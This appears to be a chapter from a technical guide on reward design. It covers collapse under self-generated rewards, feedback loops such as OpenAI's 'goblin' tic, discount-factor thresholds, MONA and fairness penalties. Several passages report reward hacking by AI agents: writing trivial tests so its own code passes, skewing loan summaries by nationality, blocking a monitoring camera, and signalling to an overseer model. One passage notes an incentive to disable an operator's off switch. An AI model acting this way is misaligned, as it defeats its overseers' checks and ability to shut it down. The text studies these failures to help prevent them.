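Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same pattern when they trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science questions. Voting improved the model temporarily, but after 500 steps the model collapsed towards a single output, which maximised agreement. Among the existing models they compared, only one with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting gains from voting. A Llama model without that pretraining made modest gains, but only after they trained it on worked examples of reasoning.

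Other rewards that score a model by its own outputs fail in different ways. He and colleagues compared five of them. Rewarding a response's total probability made responses too short, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word produced repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and one other reward degraded most slowly, but even the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

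A chart of the training reward would make these runs look successful. He et al. used the collapse to compare models. They trained seven models on the models' own votes until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate, which took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven on true answers, so it is practical to run before choosing a model.

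### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that errors should be studied across prompts, not one prompt at a time. A training step sums the updates from many prompts and applies the result to one shared set of weights. With 64 to 128 prompts per step, a prompt's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, so a wrong vote does little harm by itself. The harm depends on error coherence, meaning how far the errors on different prompts push the weights in the same direction.

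A hundred updates of size 1 add up to 100 if they all point in the same direction, but only to about √100 = 10 if their directions are unrelated. Updates towards true answers partly share a direction, presumably because better reasoning helps on many problems at once. If the errors don't share a direction, the useful part of the total update grows faster than they do as the number of prompts rises.

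Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same responses with votes and with true answers, then comparing the two updates. They used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for the noise of sampling prompts, the cosine was 1 within error on all five models they tried. They also corrupted the true answers deliberately, with these results on one small model:

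| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, about 20% of scores flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, about 30% flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It made no more errors than random flipping, but its errors all favoured short responses.

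Random errors shorten the expected update but don't change its direction. If the program flips a score r, which is 0 or 1, with probability 0.2, its expected value becomes 0.6r + 0.2. Subtracting the group average removes the 0.2, so the expected update is 60% as long. Wilson and colleagues call this shortening "shrinkage" and the part of an update that points in a different direction "misdirection". Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, but misdirection can teach the model something else.

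The comparison covers only prompts where some responses were right and others wrong, because the true-answer update is zero on the rest. In one batch, this left 164 of 256 prompts. Votes can still update the model on the other 92, including those where every response is wrong. Adding these prompts made the vote's update considerably larger but didn't measurably change its expected direction.

Wilson and colleagues followed 66 hard problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Since none of the 66 problems was used in the training run, the correction must have come from other problems, which explains how a model can learn from votes that are often wrong.

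Training on true answers still improved the model's majority answer more than training on votes did. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the original model's majority answer was right 74.7% of the time. After 20 steps, it was right 77.2% of the time with votes and 84.5% with true answers. The accuracy of single responses rose by similar amounts, 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers, so training on votes mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often.

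### How a model can learn from wrong votes and later collapse

Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps, and updates with the same expected direction may still produce different results over hundreds of steps. Over the nine steps where they tracked the errors, the sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. It grew much more slowly than the sum of the true-answer updates, but a small component shared by the errors can matter if training continues long enough.

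Batch size may also matter. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, on three models, the shared direction in the true-answer updates begins to dominate at batches of 37 to 66 prompts. They used 256 prompts per step, while Shafayat and colleagues used 16. Smaller batches make the direction of each step less accurate, although unrelated errors could still average out over many steps.

Probably a more important reason is that error coherence can change during training. Answering 1 to every problem is a coherent error, since it is the same each time. At first the model rarely does this, so 1 loses nearly every vote and training discourages it. But on a hard problem the other answers may be so scattered that 1 needs only a fifth of the responses to win. Each such win makes the model more likely to answer 1 on other problems, where 1 then wins more votes. The habit's loop gain can start well below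 1 and later rise above it.

This account is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues didn't follow a run through to collapse. But it fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that collapse comes sooner on harder problems.

He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. In one run with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still got better at problems outside the set. Part of the explanation is that the loop on each prompt ended once every response agreed, because all the advantages were then zero and the reward term dropped out of the update. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the responses disagree. If the model can't solve them, the easiest way to make its responses agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

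A model's earlier training also affects how well it copes with prompt-specific errors. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer to each problem. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models did worse once half were wrong. Low error coherence therefore doesn't make a self-generated reward safe for every model.

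### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward that favours one kind of response on every prompt has coherent errors from the start. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in its commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

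With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more noticeable, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The instructions for this setting were to be playful and undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

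The habit could then feed itself through reused training data:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses mention goblins.
3. The model produces more responses of this kind.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.
5. The model uses the word more readily, so later responses contain more goblins for OpenAI to reuse.

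A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

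There is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins and that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting. How much the reused data contributed is less certain. A loop through the data would explain the increase in goblins in GPT-5.5, but so might a direct effect of the faulty reward on that model. OpenAI published no comparison of training with and without the reused responses, so nobody outside the company can estimate the loop gain.

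A single cycle of this loop can span successive models, so a test within one training run could miss it. The early figures were also easy to dismiss because one mention of a goblin in an answer does no harm. A designer could compare how often words and phrases appear in the outputs of successive models and investigate any that keep becoming more frequent, even if they seem harmless.

### Loops that form after training

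A loop can also form in a model with fixed weights. Its earlier outputs, and the scores or reactions they received, may go back into its context, the text it reads before responding. In-context reward hacking happens when this feedback leads the model to produce outputs that score better but serve the real purpose worse.

Suppose a language model writes titles for a video app and sees last week's titles with their click counts. If the most exaggerated title got the most clicks, the model may imitate it this week. The new titles then become next week's examples, and the most exaggerated of them may get the most clicks again. Freezing the weights and the reward function doesn't prevent this loop, because the feedback reaches the model through the record of past titles.

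The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment with a similar loop, in which one model repeatedly judged another model's output. The judge's score could keep rising while the true quality fell, which is easy to miss if that score is the only measure recorded.

Estimating the gain of such a loop takes fairly little compute because it needs no training. The designer gives two copies of the model the same history, adds an exaggerated title to one copy's history, and compares the titles they write next. Several rounds give a better estimate than one, since the effect may build up slowly. Clearing the history cuts the loop but also stops the model from learning anything useful from past results. A compromise is to keep the titles and remove the click counts, although the model may still imitate whatever style it sees most.

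### Where each remedy cuts the loop

Outside labels break the loop in which a model's own answers decide what earns a reward, and they may not need to cover every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on another kind of self-generated reward, in which an evaluator answers questions about each response. Late in training, the model learned to get a "yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator true answers on 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented this.

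An automatic proof checker is another outside source. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model's votes select a candidate answer, and a formal proof determines whether it earns the reward. When verification failed, falling back on the majority vote gave worse results than using votes alone, and giving no reward worked better. The method's own fallback scored 6.1 points higher on average than the majority-vote fallback. An outside check therefore helps little if the original loop returns whenever the check gives no answer.

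*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the same model to check its own reasoning, and discards prompts on which the model rejects the majority answer. With majority voting alone, the share of responses that received the correct reward fell from about 95% to 80%. With the checker, it stayed above 90%. The share can start this high even though about 30% of the majority answers were wrong, because a wrong answer that differs from the majority answer still correctly earns nothing. First-attempt accuracy was about 3 to 4 percentage points higher than with voting alone. But the checker itself learns from majority votes, so an error that the model makes both when solving and when checking can still pass the check. Breaking the loop completely would require independent evidence.

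A fixed teacher model can supply the votes instead of the model in training, so that nothing the model learns affects them. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from the original model kept training stable, with results similar to those of ordinary voting. These labels can still be wrong, and training still reinforces their errors, but the model no longer amplifies those errors through its own votes. In the one-prompt example, the wrong answer's probability goes from 0.60 to 0.67, 0.74 and 0.79 when a fixed model supplies the three votes, compared with 0.67, 0.78 and 0.91 when the model in training supplies them.

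A fixed teacher also becomes less useful as the model improves. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes (33% of prompts correct, compared with 35%). But the old labels produced only 63% of the update that the true answers would have produced, compared with 98% for current votes. Most of this shortfall was shrinkage, which slows learning more than it misdirects it, so the finding needn't contradict Shafayat and colleagues' results.

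Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, use a teacher that slowly follows the model. If each step moved the teacher 1% of the way towards the current model, it would absorb 63% of a lasting change after 100 steps. Their teacher moves faster at first and more slowly later. This delays the feedback without removing it, so a habit with a gain above 1 can still grow. They report stable training, but the gains over voting were uneven. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.4% on school mathematics, compared with 89.8% under voting, but 14.5% on a competition test, compared with 15.8%. In another version, the model also answers a reworded copy of each question, and the majority answer to each wording is used to reward responses to the other. This makes errors that depend on the wording less likely to be rewarded, but a model that answered 1 to everything would still be rewarded.

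Early stopping limits the number of passes through the loop but leaves the loop intact. At a gain of 0.9, five rounds multiply a change by about 4.1, instead of the 10 it would approach if the rounds continued indefinitely. The reward can't show when to stop because it keeps rising. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their test sets, so true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174, were enough to choose when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* warns that stopping early avoids the collapse but doesn't remove the weakness behind it. Anyone who later resumes training from the saved model will restart the loop.

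Data filtering can break a loop at two points. Shafayat and colleagues filtered the problems going into training. They kept the third on which the model was most often right, or on which its answers most often agreed with each other, and saw no collapse in three passes through the data. Selecting by agreement doesn't require knowing the true answers, but it may keep problems on which the model is confidently wrong. OpenAI filtered the responses going back into training, using a list of words. This can break the loop completely for the listed words, but only after someone has noticed them, and the reward will still reinforce anything else it scores highly. OpenAI therefore had to remove the reward as well.

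In the video app, the bonus for clicks on different topics creates a loop because users become familiar only with what the app shows them. The designer could fill one slot in twenty at random and estimate users' interests from those slots alone. The agent could then no longer suppress evidence of interest in a topic by not showing it. Users' tastes would still respond to the other nineteen slots, so the designer would need to measure the gain again after the change.

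## Choosing the discount factor when actions change later rewards

Whether a loop is worth exploiting depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the video app's agent can show a video that loses it one click today but makes the user slightly easier to please, which adds 0.05 clicks to every later visit. Those later clicks are worth

0.05 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.05 × γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the discounted gain is 0.45, less than the click the agent gives up. At γ = 0.99 it is 4.95. The gain equals the cost at γ = 20/21 (about 0.952), and above this threshold the agent does better by showing the video. For a cost of c now and a gain of b at every later step, the threshold is c/(b + c).

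The threshold rises if the effect wears off. If a share ρ of the effect survives from each visit to the next, the threshold is c/(b + cρ), which is 0.98 when ρ is 0.97. If ρ is 0.95 or less, the influence doesn't increase the agent's return at any γ below 1, because the later clicks add up to at most one. A designer therefore needs to know both how much people change and how long the change lasts.

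The same arithmetic applies to influence that the designer wants. Introducing a user to an unfamiliar topic also loses clicks now and brings more later. If it loses one click now and adds 0.1 clicks to each later visit, its threshold is 0.909. With any γ between 0.909 and 0.952, the introduction increases the discounted return but the manipulation does not. If both actions have the same initial loss and later gain, no value of γ can separate them.

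These thresholds are per step, so they depend on what counts as a step. If users start opening the app twice a day instead of once, a γ of 0.95 per visit becomes about 0.90 per day, and the agent looks half as far ahead in calendar time.

### Rewards that grow while the agent waits

Some quantities grow faster the more of them there is. Suppose the app builds up goodwill by showing no adverts, goodwill grows by 5% per step, and the agent can convert it into advertising revenue once. If goodwill starts at 1, converting it after n steps yields 1.05ⁿ, which has a discounted value of (1.05γ)ⁿ.

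At γ = 0.94, 1.05γ is 0.987, so each step of waiting lowers the discounted value of the harvest by 1.3%, and the agent should harvest at once. At γ = 0.97, 1.05γ is 1.0185, so each step of waiting raises that value by almost 2%, and a harvest after 100 steps is worth about six times as much as a harvest now. Waiting one more step is always better, so no best policy exists. An agent that always chooses the better option never harvests and never receives any reward from the advertising term. Raising the term's weight doesn't help, because the weight multiplies the value of harvesting now and later equally.

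Waiting gives a higher discounted return whenever γ(1 + g) exceeds 1, where g is the growth per step. For g = 0.05, the threshold for γ is again 20/21. The two cases have the same threshold because leaving one unit in the stock reduces the current reward by 1 and makes a further 0.05 available at every later step.

Real stocks eventually stop growing, which limits how long the agent postpones harvesting. Suppose the growth rate is 5% when the stock is nearly empty and falls steadily to zero at full capacity. The agent should harvest when the growth rate drops to 1/γ − 1. A higher γ therefore means a longer wait, with harvesting at 38% of capacity for γ = 0.97 and at 80% for γ = 0.99.

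Training can hide this fault by giving runs a last step, which a live app doesn't have. If every simulated run stops after 1,000 steps and the agent can observe the step count, the best policy is to harvest on the last step, so the agent receives this reward term in every run.

### When γ makes no difference

In a task that never ends, there is a way of scoring policies under which γ itself is inert. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, take the result from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Let d(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s in the long run, and r̄ its average reward per step. Pick a starting state at random according to these shares. One step later the agent's chance of being in each state is still d(s), because these are the shares the policy settles into, and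 the same is true after every further step. The expected reward is therefore r̄ at each step, and the discounted sum is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, derive the same formula algebraically. A state's value is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging this over the states the policy visits gives V̄ = r̄ + γV̄, which rearranges to V̄ = r̄/(1 − γ).

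Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 thus multiplies every policy's score by ten and leaves their order unchanged. This is consistent with the threshold of 0.952, which compares two actions from the agent's current state, before it has incurred the one-time loss of reward. That loss does not affect a long-run average, however large it is. A designer who ranks policies by average reward has therefore decided, in effect, that any permanent gain justifies the one-time loss needed to get it.

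An example in Schneckenreither (2020), *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, shows the difference the starting point makes. An agent repeatedly chooses between two errands. The printer loop takes 5 steps and pays 5 at the end, for an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and pays 20, for an average of 2. (The text prints the mail reward as 10, but its average and its threshold both require 20.) From the state where the agent chooses, the mail loop is better only if

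20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) > 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

which simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ above about 0.803. At γ = 0.5, the printer loop is worth 0.32 from that state and the mail loop 0.04. Averaged over the states each policy visits, however, the printer loop is worth 2 and the mail loop 4. The mail loop's average includes the states just before its large reward, which are a long way off when the agent has to choose.

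Most learning algorithms choose actions based on the agent's current state. Q-learning, for instance, takes the action with the highest estimated discounted return from that state, so γ changes the policy it learns. Naik and colleagues describe a further difficulty in large problems, where a neural network can't represent every possible policy. One representable policy may then be better in some states and another in others, and discounting alone doesn't determine which is best overall. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

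Setting γ very close to 1 is an imperfect substitute. In another of Schneckenreither's examples, two loops both average a reward of 1 per step, but one gives its reward sooner. At γ = 0.99, the better first action has a value of 100.502 and the other 100.482. An error of 0.1% in a network's estimates can easily reverse their order.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues report in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) that their average-reward method beat discounted methods on a set of never-ending tasks. Average-reward methods typically need an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out many irreversible actions. They are also of little use for comparing policies on tasks that end. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, if the reward is zero forever after the end, every policy has a long-run average of zero.

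### An ending that the agent can influence

One common justification for discounting is that the process might stop. If the process has a 1% chance of ending at each step, regardless of what the agent does, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted total at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a single γ may misrepresent the risk of stopping when that risk depends on the agent's state or actions.

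The effect can be large. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that runs indefinitely expects a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If its policy adds a 1% risk of ending at each step, the return falls to

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

although each step still pays 1. To avoid that risk, the agent would accept a cut in its reward from 1 to just over 0.5 per step.

This is useful if the risk is that an annoyed user deletes the app, but less desirable if the risk is that an operator switches the agent off, because disabling the switch would then double the return. At γ = 0.9, the same risk lowers the return only from 10 to about 9.2, so a lower γ greatly weakens the incentive to keep running but doesn't remove it.

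A designer can also count the risk twice by mistake. If γ = 0.99 accounts for the 1% of users who leave after each visit, and the simulator also removes that 1%, the agent plans as though departures were twice as common. The designer should represent departures in the simulator or the discount, but not both, and only the simulator can model how the agent's choices affect them.

### Discounts that depend on the state or action

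Another option is to let the discount vary. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives each combination of state and action its own discount, generalising a formalism that Martha White proposed in 2017. The return becomes

r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + …

where γ₀ is the discount attached to the first action, γ₁ to the second, and so on. The app's designer could use a discount of 0.99 between videos and 0 at the end of a visit. The agent would then plan the order of videos within a visit but gain nothing from changing the user's tastes for the next one. It would also stop caring whether the user came back.

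The paper's main argument is that a fixed discount can't express some reasonable preferences. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with low, middle and high paths, which the designer values at 100, 0 and 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Rewards that fit the designer's values for the high path and four routes with jumps make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20. This reverses the designer's ordering of those two paths, and the same reversal happens at every fixed γ. A model with a fixed discount can still give the best policy its correct value, so the errors are in the values of worse policies. These errors matter when the agent can't find or represent the best policy.

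A variable discount is also something the agent can manipulate. Suppose one action pays 1 with a discount of 0.99, and another pays 3 with a discount of 0.95. Repeated for ever, the first is worth 100 and the second 60, so the agent gives up two thirds of its reward per step to keep its later rewards from shrinking. The causal diagram therefore needs a node for the discount, with an arrow from the action. (Discounts for repeated choices, which reduce the reward for picking the same option again, are a different device.)

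The paper allows discounts above 1 at some steps, as long as later rewards shrink in the long run. A designer who uses such discounts must keep the agent from staying where the discount exceeds 1, or the endless postponement returns.

### Short horizons and the training loop around them

A low γ discourages unwanted influence that raises later rewards, but not influence that raises the reward in the same step. At γ = 0.5, an action that lowers the current reward by 1 has to add more than 1 to the reward at every later step to increase the return. At γ = 0, later rewards don't count at all, but a flattering reply that earns a good rating immediately is just as attractive. A low γ also removes the reason to introduce users to new topics or to earn their trust.

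Even with γ = 0, the training procedure can restore the incentive to influence later rewards. In the cooperate-or-defect test by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating gives a higher discounted return only if γ exceeds 0.5, yet learners with γ = 0 cooperated when an outer loop copied the best of them. The loop ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval between replacements. A learner that had cooperated on the step before received an extra 1 on that last step, so selection favoured cooperators even though each learner was trained only on immediate reward. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more likely.

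It even happened when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was exploiting a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is receiving the benefit. They offer a similar explanation for the Q-learning agents that kept cooperating without any outer loop. Defecting gives a reward of 0.5 after cooperation but −0.5 after defection. An agent that defects repeatedly mostly receives −0.5, so its estimate of defecting's value falls, while repeated cooperation gives a reward of 0.

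The proposed fix is context swapping. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that gives something up for a later benefit leaves that benefit to the next learner. In the simple tests, this cut cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

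Context swapping didn't work in the simulated news recommender, possibly because an accurate recommender there shifts users' interests without first sacrificing anything. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which is doubtful when the copies are groups of users who talk to each other.

A company's selection process can also act as an outer loop. If the company trains several recommenders at γ = 0 and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month, it selects for effects that take a month to appear. This selection pressure is weak with a few candidates, but it builds up if the company repeats the process and trains each new version from the last winner.

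### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent trained at γ = 0 has no incentive to prepare for anything, unless the reward for the present step reflects the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose adding that foresight on purpose. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises only

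immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but mustn't base the approval on how the action actually turned out. The recommender that earns predicted clicks instead of real ones, from the section on causal diagrams, is a special case with approval and no immediate reward.

Under MONA, the agent's present action cannot affect the reward it is maximising through later states, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later trick. It can still gain by impressing the overseer now. MONA is therefore a remedy for multi-step reward hacking but not for single-step tricks.

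Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards. In one task a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned more training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

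In a second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a fair agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by making its summaries sound more negative for some nationalities, while the MONA agent stayed at about 0.4.

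The third task was a small grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original experiment's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did this, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

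There is some doubt about why MONA worked in the programming task. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview with one of the paper's authors, podcast host Daniel Filan objects that trivial tests are still correct, so a scorer that looked only at correctness would give them full marks. Lindner replies that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, as a person would, and says the team didn't run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. Part of the result may therefore come from the scorer rewarding thoroughness when its instructions didn't ask for it.

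The approval also has to stay independent of outcomes. In the loan task, when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy. Filan, crediting the researcher Richard Ngo, describes a separate problem with forecasts. If an overseer imagines where a plan leads and wrongly likes the result, the overseer rewards the first step of a bad plan.

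Good approval is hard to supply. In the grid, it came from a policy that already solved the task correctly. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best of these runs produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence either way about learned approval, because it comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat.

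MONA loses some performance because of its design. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy if the approval is perfect, and that it at least matches an expert whose value estimates supply the approval. With an ordinary overseer, though, the agent has no incentive to learn a plan whose merit the overseer can't see. The researchers doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which human experts at first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the day, where they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

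The horizon can also lie between these extremes. In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps the agent optimised over. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but it needed a longer horizon to do the task well when noise was added to the approval. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Such a cut-off gives full weight to rewards just inside it and none to those beyond, while discounting by γ never reduces the weight to zero.

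### Sweeping γ and reading the thresholds

A designer can sweep γ to find the values at which the best behaviour changes. This works best in a small simulation of the real task, where the designer can calculate the best policy exactly.

1. For each path from an action to a later reward, estimate the cost, the later gain and how long the gain lasts, and calculate the threshold. For anything that compounds, the threshold is 1/(1 + g).
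2. Space the test values by horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and not by γ itself. Values of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 give horizons of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps.
3. Calculate the best policy at each value from the same starting states. Where two neighbouring values give different policies, test a value halfway between them, and repeat until the switching point is clear.
4. Record the wanted behaviour, the unwanted behaviour and the undiscounted reward per step. Discounted returns at different values of γ aren't comparable, since a steady reward of 1 comes to 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.
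5. Train the real learning algorithm at several values on each side of every switching point, with several runs at each and with whatever outer loop or model selection the final system will use.

Dewanto and Gallagher cite a proof that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is best throughout. Once γ passes the last boundary between intervals, the best policy no longer changes. That boundary depends on how slowly actions take effect in the environment, so it can't be found from the reward formula alone.

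A switch near a calculated threshold suggests that the designer has understood the path. If no calculation predicted the switch, the designer may have missed a path or estimated a gain badly. If the exact best policy switches but the trained agent doesn't, the incentive exists but the learner hasn't found it, and a longer run or a different algorithm might. If the agent instead exploits a loop below its threshold, the training procedure is probably the cause.

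Performance doesn't always improve as the horizon gets longer. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task where an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. A sweep that tests only a low and a high γ could miss a failure like this at intermediate values. Changing γ can also change the objective in ways unrelated to foresight. For instance, a progress reward that omits the discount factor gets weaker as γ rises.

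The designer can then look for a γ above the thresholds of the investments the agent should make and below the thresholds of the influence it shouldn't exert, with a margin for error in the estimates. For example, if the unwanted gain of 0.05 clicks could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, its threshold lies between 0.943 and 0.962, and γ should stay below 0.943. If a wanted investment has a higher threshold than an unwanted influence, no single γ will work, and the designer has to cut the unwanted path or change what the reward term measures.

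## Terms that equalise outcomes between groups

An equalisation term rewards making two or more quantities equal, and designers often use one to make a system fair. Suppose the video app serves English speakers well and Welsh speakers badly, with average satisfaction scores of 8 and 5. The designer adds a penalty on the gap:

reward = total benefit − λ × gap

The present scores of (8, 5) give a reward of 13 − 3λ. If the agent serves the English speakers worse, until both groups score 5, the reward is 10, which is higher than the present reward when λ exceeds 1. If the agent can reach (6, 6), the reward is 12, which is higher than the reward for (5, 5) at every λ and higher than the reward for (8, 5) when λ exceeds one third. A large λ therefore does harm mainly when the agent has no good way to help the group that is behind.

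Rearranging the formula shows where the threshold of 1 comes from:

reward = (1 + λ) × lower score + (1 − λ) × higher score

Above λ = 1, the weight on the better-off group is negative, so the agent gains reward by making that group worse off even if nobody else benefits, which is called levelling down. The threshold is lower if the designer averages the benefit over all users. If English speakers are a share w of the users, lowering their score by 1 reduces the average benefit by w and the penalty by λ, so levelling down increases the reward once λ exceeds w. When the better-off group is a tenth of the users, a λ just above 0.1 is enough.

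The gap doesn't change when both groups' benefits rise or fall by the same amount. It is 3 whether the benefits are (8, 5), (6, 3) or (18, 15). The total benefit differs in these cases, but many objectives don't include it. A lender's reward, for example, is its own profit, so a penalty on the gap between two groups of borrowers does nothing to stop both groups from getting poorer.

Once the gap is closed, the term only discourages the agent from reopening it, even by helping someone. Moving from (5, 5) to (7, 5) changes the reward by 2 − 2λ, so an agent with λ above 1 rejects the improvement. Like the complaints penalty, the gap penalty can also fall when unhappy users leave, because losing the least satisfied Welsh speakers raises their group's average.

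### Levelling down and the case for parity

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in systems that their designers have tried to make fair. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designer can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. When the false alarms become unacceptable, a gap remains, and the designer can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. This relabelling helps no Black patient and leaves some white patients' cancers undetected.

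Standard methods tend to lower the better-off group's results because they select the most accurate system that treats the groups equally. Changing a label reduces accuracy least where the system's prediction is least certain, and both groups contain such cases. Moving both groups' results toward each other therefore loses less accuracy than raising one group all the way to the other's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with larger decision trees than usual. With all three parity measures they tried, one group's results rose and the other's fell. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Researchers usually report only the gap between groups, which doesn't show whether any group's results fell, so a designer should log each group's outcome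 separately.

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether such a change is an improvement in any way. According to the levelling-down objection, anyone who thinks equality is good in itself must say it is, even though nobody is better off. For example, a city could make access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing, and the objectors see nothing good in that. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down fails to show equal concern for people, weakens solidarity and contributes to stigma.

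Strict egalitarians reply that inequality is bad in itself. Some say this is true only when people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. On this view justice is comparative, so people who have enough can still legitimately complain about getting less than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite researchers who apply this to prediction, arguing that nobody could adequately justify making more errors for one group than for another.

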